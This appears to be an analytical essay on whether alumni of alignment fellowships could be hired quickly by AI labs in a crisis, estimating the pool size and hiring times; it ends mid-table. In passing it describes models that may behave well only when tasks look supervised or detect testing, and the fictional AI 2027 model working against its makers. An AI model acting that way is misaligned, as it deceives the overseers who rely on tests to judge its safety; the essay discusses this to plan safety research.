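# Trained alignment researchers as a hiring reserve for AI labs in a crisis

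## What a reserve of alignment researchers is meant to do

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Researchers do this work at frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and at nonprofits, universities and government institutes. Paid, mentored research fellowships lasting a few months, such as MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, have prepared hundreds of people for this work, and many of their alumni work outside frontier labs. A reserve would consist of trained people outside the labs who could and would join one at short notice.

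A lab might need a reserve of alignment researchers if it trained a model, ran its usual tests and found the model far more capable than its researchers had forecast. The model might complete tasks they had expected to stay out of reach for another year and, in some transcripts, appear to detect that it was being tested. The lab's leadership would have to decide whether to train the model further, let staff use it or release it. The alignment team might say that it needed twice as many people within weeks to answer those questions. It would then matter whether the lab could hire them that quickly and whether they would be of any use by the time they arrived.

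### What the extra people would do

An alignment researcher in a lab mostly designs, runs and interprets experiments that measure suspected problems in a model. Suppose the worry is that a model behaves well only when a task looks supervised. The researcher first designs a test, such as a set of programming tasks with a chance to cheat, each in a version that looks supervised and one that does not. The researcher then writes code to run the model through the tasks many times, and may also build a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw, to see whether the test catches it. If the model cheats more in the unsupervised version, it may be hiding this behaviour when a task looks supervised, or the instructions in the unsupervised version may simply have been vaguer. To find out which, someone has to read the transcripts and test further variants of the tasks.

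All of this informs a judgment about whether the model is safe to train further or release, but the evidence often doesn't settle it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that people at both organisations remained quite unsure what to make of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. In a crisis, a lab would need several judgments of this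 kind in far less than eleven weeks.

### How a fellowship trains them

MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is an independent fellowship in Berkeley and London. Its calendar gives a fair idea of what it takes to turn a capable applicant into an alignment researcher. Applications for the winter 2027 programme closed on 6 September 2026. Applicants write two long answers and take a 20-minute reasoning test. On the empirical track, those who advance take one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill, of which the coding assessment lasts three to five hours. They then rank the streams they would like to join, which are sets of projects under mentors who share a research agenda. Mentors review the applications in October and early November, often adding their own interviews and work tests. Offers go out by mid-November, and the programme starts on 19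 January 2027.

Fellows then work full time on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks. Each meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, whose job is to keep projects moving. Fellows usually submit a research plan midway and present their work at a closing symposium, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. Mentors from Anthropic run a joint stream on subjects such as AI control (preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to), scalable oversight (supervising models whose work people cannot easily check) and model organisms. These mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying some out. From the second week, each fellow has a project and a primary mentor who makes the main decisions on it. Fellows usually produce a paper as first or joint first author, but they often need funding and mentoring beyond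 the programme to finish it.

The extension serves that purpose by giving fellows a further 6 to 12 months of paid, mentored research. According to the announcement *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, over 80% of fellows get an extension. Most fellows therefore train for about eight to fifteen months, including the initial 10 or 12 weeks.

Training also takes a lot of senior researchers' time. MATS's Summer 2026 cohort, its largest up to then, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and Anthropic's alignment science team was among the groups supervising them. In an emergency, a lab would want these mentors working on its own models, so training would probably slow down just when the lab wanted more of it.

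### The argument for a reserve

The case for keeping trained people within reach rests on four premises:

1. Demand for safety work jumps in a crisis, beyond what a lab's existing staff can do.
2. Training a new alignment researcher takes longer than the crisis lasts.
3. Trained people exist outside the labs.
4. A lab can move them in fast enough to matter.

The premises about training and about moving people in are both claims about time, and together they define the sort of crisis in which a reserve helps. Let J be the time a lab needs to recruit a trained outsider, vet them and get them to useful output, and let T be the time it takes to train a novice beforehand. The outsider is useful after J, the novice after T + J. If the lab has a time C before it must decide, a reserve makes the difference only where

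J < C < T + J.

The reserve arrives too late if a lab has less time than J, the time it takes to hire from the reserve. If the lab has more than T + J, where T is the time it takes to train a researcher, it could train people from scratch, and the reserve only gets them there sooner. Judging by the MATS calendar, T is about seven months, from the winter application deadline to the last day of the programme on 10 April 2027, or more than thirteen months with the shortest extension. If J is an ordinary hiring cycle of, say, six months, the reserve is decisive in crises that last between six months and a little over a year, or longer if the extension counts as training. A lab that wants people within weeks would get nothing from it. The argument for a reserve therefore depends heavily on how far a lab can shorten J.

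The events of 2026 offer decent support for the claim about demand. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Even specialists can evidently misjudge the pace of AI by a wide margin. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Still, this acceleration built up over a year, which is slower than the overnight discovery in the opening case, and outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence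 that METR had found most informative.

More safety work doesn't have to mean more people if AI systems can do it. For now they seem weak at an important part of it, designing evaluations of AI models, which is where an alignment researcher's work begins. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. One of the new tasks was to design such evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed ones useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

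### How much AI progress fits into a hiring cycle

Whether training researchers takes longer than the crisis depends on how fast the models change. One measure of this is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds at a set rate, generally 50% or 80%. Task length is the time people took to do the same task. Newsroom America reports that the time horizon doubled every four months on the original chart.

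At four months per doubling, a delay of *m* months multiplies the length of task that the best models can complete by 2 to the power *m*/4:

| Delay | Doublings | Task length multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Six-month hiring cycle | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| MATS, application deadline to last day (7 months) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| The same with a six-month extension (13.6 months) | 3.4 | over 10 |

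If a lab starts hiring because of what today's model can do, the new staff will start work six months later on a model that, on the current trend, handles tasks nearly three times as long, an increase of about one and a half doublings. A lab can foresee that growth and hire for it in advance. For the purpose of a reserve, "sudden" should therefore mean that capabilities rise by something like that amount in much less than six months, so that the lab has to deal with the new model using the staff it already has.

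Newsroom America reports that, in the November update, some capabilities continue to improve exponentially on a task suite that now includes much longer and more open-ended work. ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, which would mean between 1.4 and 1.7 doublings in a six-month cycle. The estimates of the horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A lab can therefore estimate only poorly what length of task the models can manage when it starts recruiting. It can predict fairly well how much they will change while it recruits, which is more useful for planning.

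The writer Ramez Naam raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that METR's tasks favour work that a computer can mark right or wrong, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, AI improves less in six months than the table implies, and a reserve has longer to arrive. But some abilities that would alarm an alignment team, such as breaking into computer systems, are more like METR's checkable tasks than messy office work, so METR's faster rate may well apply to them.

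The pace of new models is a rougher measure, but it supports the same conclusion. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express's account of METR's report. If the July model had prompted the lab to start hiring, and hiring took six months, the new researchers would have started in January, after at least two more models had been trained. Delays also matter more now that progress is faster. At 1.9 times the old rate, six months now bring as much progress as about eleven months did before October 2025.

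Hiring does not speed up when AI progress does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that when technology accelerates but human learning and institutions do not, the effect is the same as slowing people down. If progress were ten times as fast, it would be as if people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. One remedy the essay suggests is to build understanding early, so that people need less time to get up to speed when they have to make decisions. A reserve applies the same reasoning to staff by moving T to before the crisis, though J remains.

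### Moving people in

The least doubtful premise is that trained people exist outside the labs. MATS alone has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, according to *Applying to MATS*, and not all of them went to labs. But most alumni already have jobs in the field, so they may not be free to join a lab in a crisis.

The best-known description of outsiders joining a lab in a crisis is fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as a scenario about an invented company, OpenBrain, whose most advanced model turns out to be working against its makers. In one of its two endings, OpenBrain slows down. A joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 in October 2027 to reassess, and the company "quickly vets several dozen top external alignment researchers", which multiplies its total expertise by five. A footnote in the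 other ending suggests the starting point was about ten human alignment researchers with access to the project, plus many AI copies that code fast but cannot reliably tell a good solution from one that only looks good. Growing from ten people to fifty would fit both the footnote and the fivefold increase.

In the story, the newcomers immediately help to question isolated copies of the model about its past research, catch the copies contradicting one another and gather enough evidence to shut the model down. The enlarged team can then explore dozens of research directions in parallel, and decides to train a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. By the November chapter, OpenBrain has spent October training it. Vetting, joining and first results fit into about a month, so J is a few weeks at most. The main text covers the vetting in a single clause.

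*AI 2027* doesn't show that a real lab could absorb several dozen people in a month. It drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, so informed forecasters evidently found such a hiring surge believable. But it describes itself as a forecast, not a recommendation, and concedes that the ending with the surge makes optimistic technical assumptions. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, later made a quite different proposal, calling for superintelligence to be delayed to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

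The MATS fellowship offers a partial comparison. In its Anthropic stream, fellows are assigned a project about a week after they arrive, which suggests that newcomers can start quickly where mentors have prepared projects beforehand. However, fellows arrive 19 weeks after the winter application deadline. MATS follows a cohort calendar and has no particular reason to hurry, so a lab in an emergency could probably move faster. To match the scenario, the lab would have to be about five times as fast, including the time for vetting and first results.

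## How many trained people there are and where they work now

The reserve is everyone who has been through a fellowship, minus the people who already work at a frontier lab, those who have left the field, and those who would turn a lab down or whose current work matters as much as what they would do there. Fellowships publish the total number of participants and a rough figure for those who have left the field. The other two numbers are mostly guesswork, and the size of the reserve depends more on them than on the published figures.

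### How many people the fellowships have trained

MATS is the largest programme and the best documented, though nearly all the documentation is its own. It reports that 631 people have taken part since late 2021 and that 75% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Earlier in the year, in its call for autumn applicants, MATS (2026) gave a total of over 500. It said that 80% of those who finished before 2025 worked directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded an active start-up in the field. MATS did not explain its method for either set of figures.

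The fall from 80% to 75% may reflect a change in who was counted rather than people leaving. The 80% covered only people who had finished before 2025, while the 75% includes recent fellows, some of whom were probably still looking for work. But MATS had also applied the 80% to all its alumni when it recruited for summer 2026, so the share may really have fallen a little.

Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said in January 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that 80% of the program's 446 fellows up to then had found permanent jobs in AI safety. He included in that 80% some independent researchers living on grants. About 98% of fellows had paid work of some kind. The grant-funded researchers matter a good deal for a hiring reserve because they have no employer to leave.

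The total of 631 may well include people still in the programme. Of the 120 fellows in the summer 2026 cohort, roughly 100 were probably due to continue into 2027 on an extension. A lab might find these people the easiest to recruit, since few have permanent jobs, but hiring them early would cut short the training a lab would want them for.

Most of the pool is young. Kidd gave the median age of a fellow as 27, with about 20% having no bachelor's degree and 15% holding a PhD. He said the programme then running was about 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), 18% oversight and control, 12% agency, 10% governance and 9% security. In a crisis, a lab would mainly want people from the first three areas, which add up to about 70%.

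MATS is also growing quickly, though its newest alumni are the least experienced. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, it now runs three cohorts a year. If each were as large as the summer one, MATS would train 360 people a year, more than half as many as it trained in its first four and a half years.

Other fellowships add to the total, but by less than their combined headcount. Christopher Clay, who has studied where fellows end up, compiled a dataset of 647 current participants and alumni of nine fellowships. MATS accounts for 218 of them, under half of the people it had trained by January 2026, so the dataset is far from complete. About 30% come from GovAI, Talos and IAPS, which mainly prepare people for work on AI governance and policy. Their fellows couldn't step into a team that runs experiments on models.

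Clay found that 139 of the 647 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, so adding up the programmes' published totals would count a fair number of people twice. ERA seems to feed people into other fellowships. 20% of its fellows went on to another one, compared with 7% for MATS.

### How many already work at frontier labs

MATS names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta AI among the employers of its alumni, but gives no number for any of them. No other public source appears to give the number of alumni at each lab.

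Clay estimated that 4.5% of the people in his dataset, around 30, worked at frontier labs in jobs outside the safety teams. This leaves out everyone on the safety teams, where one would expect most alumni at the labs to work, so it is not the total share of alumni at frontier labs. Clay produced his figures quickly, partly with AI tools, and judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety. He describes the results as directional.

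The size of the labs' safety teams sets a rough limit on how many MATS fellows could work on them. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated, largely from organisations' websites, that in September 2025 Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, in full-time equivalents. If all 85 had been through MATS, they would have made up 19% of its 446 fellows. Many had not, so either the true share was well under a fifth or the staff estimates were too low. Several readers objected that the analysis missed people who do safety work without belonging to an organisation or team with that label, so it is quite possible that the estimates were too low.

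The teams have also grown. Kidd said in January that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. If the safety teams at all three labs had grown that fast, which is a generous assumption, they would have gone from 85 people to 255 by September 2026, equal to 40% of MATS's 631 participants. Since labs also recruit from universities, technology companies and their own engineers, the share of alumni who work on these teams is probably well below 40%.

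### Why the alumni surveys don't settle it

A MATS survey seems to provide the missing number. MATS sent it to alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people chose to answer. MATS (2026) published a web analysis that tabulates 106 of the answers by cohort, with a column headed "frontier lab". The values in that column range from 50% to 100%. Weighted by cohort size, they average 81%, or about 86 of the 106 people.

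This column cannot be the share of alumni who got jobs at frontier labs. The page shows no definition of the term, and in the same table 83 to 100% of each cohort work at an "AI safety org", so the two categories must overlap almost completely. All 18 people in the group labelled 8.1 are counted at a frontier lab. MATS numbers its summer 2026 cohort 10.0 and uses ".1" for extensions, so at two cohorts a year 8.1 would be the extension that followed the summer 2025 programme. Those people would have barely finished their main programme when the survey went out. Also, 86 alumni would be one more than the entire safety staff of the three labs in the estimate from that same September. The label may cover any organisation that works on frontier models, or somebody may have coded the answers wrongly. Either way, the column can't be used to estimate the reserve.

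Even with clear definitions, the survey would have a bias that is hard to correct. Alumni who have spent months looking for work may be less willing to respond than those who have just joined a well-known lab. MATS warns that the respondents lean heavily towards engaged and successful alumni.

A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a fraction *r* of alumni respond, and a fraction *p* of those work in the field. If none of the people who stayed silent work in the field, the true share is *rp*. If all of them do, it is *rp* + (1 − *r*). The truth can lie anywhere between the two:

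*rp* ≤ true share ≤ *rp* + (1 − *r*).

MATS (2024) reported an earlier survey with a fairly good response rate of 46%. Of the 72 alumni who answered, 78% were doing alignment research, either in a job (49%) or independently (29%). Depending on what the non-respondents were doing, the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't rule them out. The 123 respondents to the late-2025 survey were only about 28% of the 446 people MATS had trained by that winter, so the range of possible values is 72 percentage points wide, whatever the respondents answered.

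MATS could narrow this range by looking up the people who did not respond, for instance on their professional profiles, as Clay did. It may already do this for its headline figures, but it has not published its method.

### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, a lab that needed trained alignment researchers would have found many without ordinary jobs. MATS followed up with the 36 fellows of its April to July extension about five months after it ended, and 18 responded. Six were doing independent research, four were doing PhDs and three were unemployed, so 13 of the 18 had no ordinary employer to leave. Most fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. One person had joined a lab in a technical job outside safety.

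Eighteen people are too few for a reliable percentage, but they described concrete obstacles. In a survey of 16 fellows at the end of the extension, most were worried about their technical readiness, including the three to five years of engineering experience that top labs asked for. Between 30% and 50% mentioned visas or where they could live. Some of these obstacles would matter just as much in an emergency, because a person without the right to work in the United States can't start at a San Francisco lab within days.

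The market has since become much better for strong candidates. Anthropic's alignment team has been growing at the rate Kidd described, and the company also recruits from its own fellowship. Kidd said in January that the field would always have jobs for the best people. He also said that hiring managers had money and a clear need but found it extremely hard to hire, because too few applicants met their standard.

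A second study helps to explain that standard. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what they lacked. Their main shortage was senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so organisations hired almost exclusively people who needed little guidance. Frontier labs also tended to give implementation jobs, which involve building safety methods into production systems, to engineers they already employed. Interviewees expected AI tools to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years.

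The reserve is larger in 2026 than it was in 2024, but a lab would find it harder to use. Fewer people in it are likely to be idle, and the labs have had two years to hire the people they wanted most. Those still outside include people who prefer their current work, people who don't want to work for a lab, and people whom the labs have turned down. How useful the last group would be depends on why they were turned down. An applicant rejected because nobody had time to supervise them could be capable, but the lab's senior staff would have even less time in a crisis.

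### A low and a high estimate

The table below shows how many people are left after each subtraction, with pessimistic inputs in one column and optimistic inputs in the other.

| Step | Low | High | Where the inputs come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trained | 511 | 781 | Low: MATS's 631 minus the 120 fellows of summer 2026. High: all 631, plus an assumed 150 technical alumni of other fellowships |
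| Still in the field | 383 (75%) | 625 (80%) | MATS's own two figures, extended to the other fellowships by assumption |
| Not at a frontier lab | 179 | 508 | Assumed: 40% of everyone trained is at a lab in the low case, 15% in the high case |
| Has skills the lab needs | 125 (70%) | 457 (90%) | MATS's mix of subjects in January 2026, assumed to hold for all alumni |
| Free and willing to join | 31 (25%) | 274 (60%) | Assumed, with no data behind either value |

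The figure of 150 people from other fellowships comes from the 234 entries for ERA, Pivotal, Apart and PIBBS in Clay's dataset, reduced to allow for governance work and for people who also did MATS. The 40% at frontier labs is the rough upper limit from the previous calculation, which assumed that every safety researcher at three fast-growing labs was a MATS alumnus. The 15% comes from assuming that alumni made up half of those labs' safety staff in September 2025, which would be about 10% of all fellows at the time, and adding Clay's 4.5% for other jobs.

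The final step combines several reasons people might not join a lab. Some would refuse on grounds of conscience to work for a company that builds frontier AI. Others are tied to a place by a visa, a family or a half-finished PhD, and some do work elsewhere that would be just as valuable in the crisis. Nobody seems to have asked alumni whether they would come if a lab called. A short survey could ask them, although their answers may differ from what they would do if a lab actually called.

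The reserve is therefore between about 30 and 270 people. Much of that range comes from the two inputs with the weakest evidence. Raising the share of people willing to join a lab from 25% to 60% multiplies the estimate by 2.4, and the uncertainty in the share already at labs changes it by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7. The figure that fellowships advertise most is the share of alumni still in the field, but using 80% instead of 75% for that share changes the estimate by only 8 to 14%.

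The team in *AI 2027* would need 40 newcomers to grow from ten researchers to fifty. On the low estimate, the whole reserve is too small to supply that many to even one lab, and three labs hiring at once would get about ten people each. On the high estimate, it could supply six such surges. But real teams are larger than the one in the story. If the three labs' safety teams had tripled to a combined 255 people, doubling them would take almost everyone in the high estimate. The reserve may be growing more slowly than the teams it is supposed to reinforce.

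Both estimates leave out some people who might help. In the low case, about 130 alumni have left the field, and some of them are presumably competent engineers who could return. The estimates also exclude experienced researchers who never did a fellowship and the 200 to 300 people who, according to Kidd, only took training courses that MATS helped to run. But both estimates include people whom a lab would reject after a close look. Given how selective the labs are in normal times, removing them could easily cut the numbers by another half.

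### What outside organisations would lose

When a lab hires someone from another safety organisation, the total number of people working on safety doesn't increase. The only gain is the difference in value between what they can do at the lab and what they were doing before, which could be negative for some people.

The organisations concerned are small. In September 2025 the field growth analysis put METR at 31 full-time equivalents, the UK AI Security Institute's technical staff at 50, and two nonprofits, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, at 19 and 10. Apollo tests models for deception, among other things, and Redwood works on AI control. Together the four had 110 full-time equivalents. A lab that hired 40 of the best outside researchers would be taking on about as many people as METR and Redwood have combined.

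A frontier lab could probably afford to hire researchers away from nonprofits. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that even a junior software engineer might start at around $350,000 at a frontier lab. He believed that METR, a safety nonprofit, paid more than $300,000 for most roles, but that research scientists at FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit, made roughly $100,000 to $170,000, perhaps more by then. Nonprofits also can't offer shares. People who chose a nonprofit evidently care about things other than pay, but in a crisis the lab could also sincerely tell them that they were needed most at the lab.

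The most obvious loss would be independent judgement. In its October 2026 review, METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had already crossed a warning threshold. If the reviewers had worked for Anthropic, they might have reached the same view, but it would have been an internal opinion that Anthropic could choose whether to publish. Governments have a similar problem. Joseph Bloom, a MATS alumnus, heads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute. If a lab hired him and his colleagues in an emergency, the British government would have to rely more on the lab's account of how dangerous its model was, just when it might have to decide whether to intervene.

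When a senior researcher leaves, the juniors on their projects also lose much of their guidance, and the next MATS cohort may have to be smaller. Staff at Redwood, METR and Apollo supervise MATS fellows alongside their jobs, and the interviews from late 2025 suggest that there is nobody to replace them. Losing a founder could do even more harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, and Jesse Hoogland, who runs Timaeus, a group that studies how models develop during training, both came through MATS. They are therefore counted in the starting total of the estimate above, but hiring either of them could severely damage the organisation he runs.

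There are also decent arguments for outside researchers joining labs in a crisis. Some alignment research needs direct access to the most capable models, which outsiders rarely have. The interviewees in the MATS study thought nobody could learn to build safety methods into production systems outside a lab. If one company is about to train or release a dangerous model, a strong safety team there could matter more than anything that happens elsewhere that month. Much outside research also takes years. Someone working on a theory of how models learn, with results expected in three years, loses little by spending the next three months on an urgent problem.

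A sensible hiring order would start with independent researchers, PhD students, fellows on extension and people doing long-term research, and leave evaluators and government staff where they are for as long as possible. But the people easiest to spare are often the least experienced and need the most supervision. A lab in a hurry would rather hire someone from METR who has spent years testing models for dangerous behaviour and can start without much guidance.

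The lab would also have little reason to avoid hiring METR's staff. It pays the new employee's salary, but the public and everyone who relied on METR's reviews are worse off when a review no longer takes place. If several labs were recruiting at once, one that held off out of consideration for METR might see a competitor hire the same people.

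## Selecting and signing people quickly

A frontier lab usually takes one to two months to choose a new employee, then waits for that person to leave their old job. Most of this time is spent waiting between steps, which a lab in a hurry can cut. Judging who is good enough is harder to speed up, and labs already turn away many people with the right training.

### The ordinary hiring steps

Sourcers at OpenAI find candidates by following who is working on what, then approach promising people and guide them through the early interviews. Recruiters take over for the final interviews and the offer. A sourcer for the robotics team said in OpenAI's *Careers at The Frontier* (2025), a recorded event, that she reviews over 1,000 applicants a month.

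OpenAI's *Interview guide* gives typical times for the rest. The recruiting team takes about a week to review a résumé. Suitable candidates then have an introductory call and hear within a week whether they will move on to a skills assessment, such as a coding interview or a take-home project. They get the result of that within another week. The final interviews take four to six hours, with four to six people, over one or two days. A decision follows within a week, and the recruiter may ask for references at that stage. The waits alone add up to as much as four weeks, and scheduling the call, the assessment and the interviews probably adds one to three more, for an estimated total of five to seven weeks. That is not unusually slow, since Washington State OFM's *Hiring process* gives an average of 31 days from application to offer at the state's budget office.

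People who accept an offer then have to serve a notice period, and some also need a work permit. American employees customarily give two weeks' notice, while British contracts for professional jobs often require one to three months. Anthropic sponsors visas for permanent staff and retains an immigration lawyer, but warns that it can't sponsor visas for every role or candidate.

### Which steps a lab can shorten

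OpenAI has hired someone in five days. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site relaying Business Insider, a recruiter contacted a senior engineering manager at Google on a Monday. She spoke to the hiring manager and the technical lead on Tuesday, had interviews from nine to six on Wednesday, received an offer on Thursday and signed it on Friday. She was experienced and OpenAI had approached her, so her case shows how fast the process can go for one person the lab already wants.

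The table compares usual times with the shortest that seem plausible. The usual times for the review, test, interviews and decision follow OpenAI's guide, and the other entries are estimates.

| Step | Usual time | Shortest plausible time | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | Weeks | A day | Whether the lab has kept a list |
| Résumé review and first call | Up to two weeks, plus scheduling | A day | Recruiters' time |
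| Skills test | Up to a week for the result | None | Whether the lab already knows the person's work |
| Final interviews | One or two days, plus scheduling | A day | Interviewers' time |
| References and decision | Up to a week | A day | Whether referees answer |
| Notice period | Two weeks to three months | None | The contract with the old employer |
| Work permit | Depends on the government | None | Whether the person already has one |

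A lab's recruiters can't shorten a notice period or a visa application, but the lab can start with people who face neither, such as independent researchers and fellows on extension who already have the right to work. It can also hire people in another country. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* lists London as a fallback for fellows who can't get an American visa, and a lab with a London office could do the same. A current employer might agree to release someone early in an emergency, but it would lose them without a proper handover.

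Selecting and signing a former fellow who has a work permit and no employer could therefore take about a week. It would take about three weeks for someone who has to give an employer two weeks' notice. In the inequality that defines when a reserve helps, *J* would then be mostly the time needed to vet people and for them to become useful.

Suppose a lab needs to hire 40 people at once. If each finalist had five hours of one-on-one interviews and one in three got an offer, the interviews would take 600 hours even if everyone accepted. Ten interviewers could finish in a week and a half if they did nothing else, but they would be the same senior researchers the lab needs to study its model.

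### A fellowship as a long work trial

A lab can skip most of those interviews if it hires people whose work it has already watched. The Anthropic Fellows Program gives Anthropic such a group. Fellows work full time for four months on a research question that matters to the company, with an Anthropic researcher as mentor. They receive $3,850 a week in the United States and about $15,000 a month for computing. They go through the usual hiring steps before the fellowship begins, with a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion.

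A fellow who works 40-hour weeks for four months puts in nearly 700 hours, while a set of final interviews takes about five. By the end of the fellowship, the mentor knows how the fellow plans an experiment, what they do when a result makes no sense and how much help they need. The programme was at one point more explicitly a trial. In a 2025 advertisement, Anthropic described a fellowship of about two months, which it could extend by four depending on progress and performance.

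But the trial leaves out part of the job, because fellows primarily use external infrastructure, such as open-source models and the public interfaces to commercial ones. A mentor therefore learns little about how a fellow would cope with Anthropic's internal code, and the company still has to vet anyone it hires before giving them access. The outside work can still be directly useful. According to Anthropic, one fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) after seeing only a handful of attacks. The method became a key part of the safeguards the company used when it released its more dangerous models.

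The programme doesn't sponsor visas. Fellows must live in the United States, Britain or Canada during the fellowship and have the right to work there full time. This shuts out some capable applicants, but it helps in a hiring surge because every former fellow has had the right to work in one of these countries. Some fellows' work permits will have expired, particularly those of foreign students.

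Former fellows are worth more to Anthropic than to its competitors. If OpenAI wanted to hire one quickly, it would have the person's published paper and perhaps a reference from a mentor who works for Anthropic, which might want to hire the same person that week.

In an emergency, a hiring surge would have to rely on people who had already finished a fellowship, because starting a new cohort would take too long. Anthropic (2026) set a deadline of 3 May for a cohort starting on 20 July, though it said it might accommodate other start dates in exceptional circumstances. The 11 weeks between those dates and the four months of the fellowship add up to about six and a half months.

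### How many fellows Anthropic hires

Anthropic's published figures on hiring fellows look inconsistent because some count offers and others count hires. In December 2025 it said it had hired 40% of its first cohort full time, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025). It had planned for 10 to 15 people in that cohort, so it probably hired four to six. In its advertisement for the next round, which had a January 2026 deadline, Anthropic said over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. By May, it put the share with an offer at 25–50%. In its latest announcement, it says over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work full time on AI safety.

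These figures can all be true. In any one group, at least as many people must get offers as join. The 25–50% range probably shows how the offer rate varied between cohorts, and an overall joining rate a little above 35% fits within it if most people accepted. Dividing one figure by another would not give a reliable acceptance rate, because they cover different cohorts.

The 35% figure is the most useful for estimating a reserve because it covers the most people and counts those who joined rather than those who received offers. Anthropic says that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, but not how many belong to past cohorts. If all 200 belong to past cohorts, about 70 joined and 130 didn't. If 60 were still in the programme, about 49 of the other 140 joined and 91 didn't.

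The earlier estimate of 30 to 270 available people left out these former Anthropic fellows. After the same deductions for people who have left the field, lack the right skills or wouldn't come, they would add roughly 10 to 55. The true addition is smaller, because some of them also did MATS or now work at another lab. The newer cohorts also include people who did not train in safety. USC Viterbi (2026), the careers service of an American engineering school, lists five tracks for January 2027, including reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems.

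However, an offer rate of 25–50% means that Anthropic made no offer to at least half of these fellows, even though its researchers had watched them work for months. Some may not have wanted a job there, but the programme looks for people who would be interested. Most of the former fellows Anthropic could sign fastest are therefore people it has already decided not to hire.

### Programmes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

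OpenAI has just begun to build a similar list. Its pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and gives fellows OpenAI mentors, a stipend and support for computing. OpenAI (2026) closed applications on 3 May and promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July. Fellows started 19 weeks after the deadline, as in MATS's winter programme. They have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so OpenAI will learn about as much from this trial as Anthropic does from its own. The pilot can't have a meaningful conversion rate until the first cohort finishes.

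Google DeepMind doesn't seem to run its own safety fellowship, but its researchers supervise MATS fellows in London. The *MATS's Google DeepMind* page lists projects such as studying what happens to a model that has a secret during training. One of the mentors is Victoria Krakovna, who works on deceptive alignment and AI control. Google DeepMind can learn as much about these fellows as Anthropic learns about its own, although neither Google DeepMind nor MATS appears to publish how many of them the company hires.

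### The hiring bar

Ryan Kidd's account of the job market helps explain why a lab with open posts rejects people it has helped to train. He told The Cognitive Revolution that, for a fast-growing organisation, the main constraint is whether a person is good enough to justify the extra management. He estimated that a manager at OpenAI usually has 10 to 20 staff already, and believed that one person in Anthropic's alignment science team managed 18.

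One can write this standard as an inequality. Let *v* be the value of a new person's work in a week, *h* the hours of senior staff time they take up, and *w* what an hour of that time is worth to the lab. Leaving salary aside, hiring the person makes sense only if

*v* > *hw*.

A crisis raises *v*, because the work is more urgent, but it also raises *w*, because everyone needs the senior staff at the same time. If both double, the same people meet the standard as before. More people become worth hiring only if the value of extra work rises faster than the value of senior time, or if the lab finds work that needs less supervision. People with a very low *h* are worth hiring even without a crisis, and a lab that knew about them has probably already tried to hire them.

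MATS is very selective, but that doesn't mean its alumni meet this standard. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes the summer 2026 round:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
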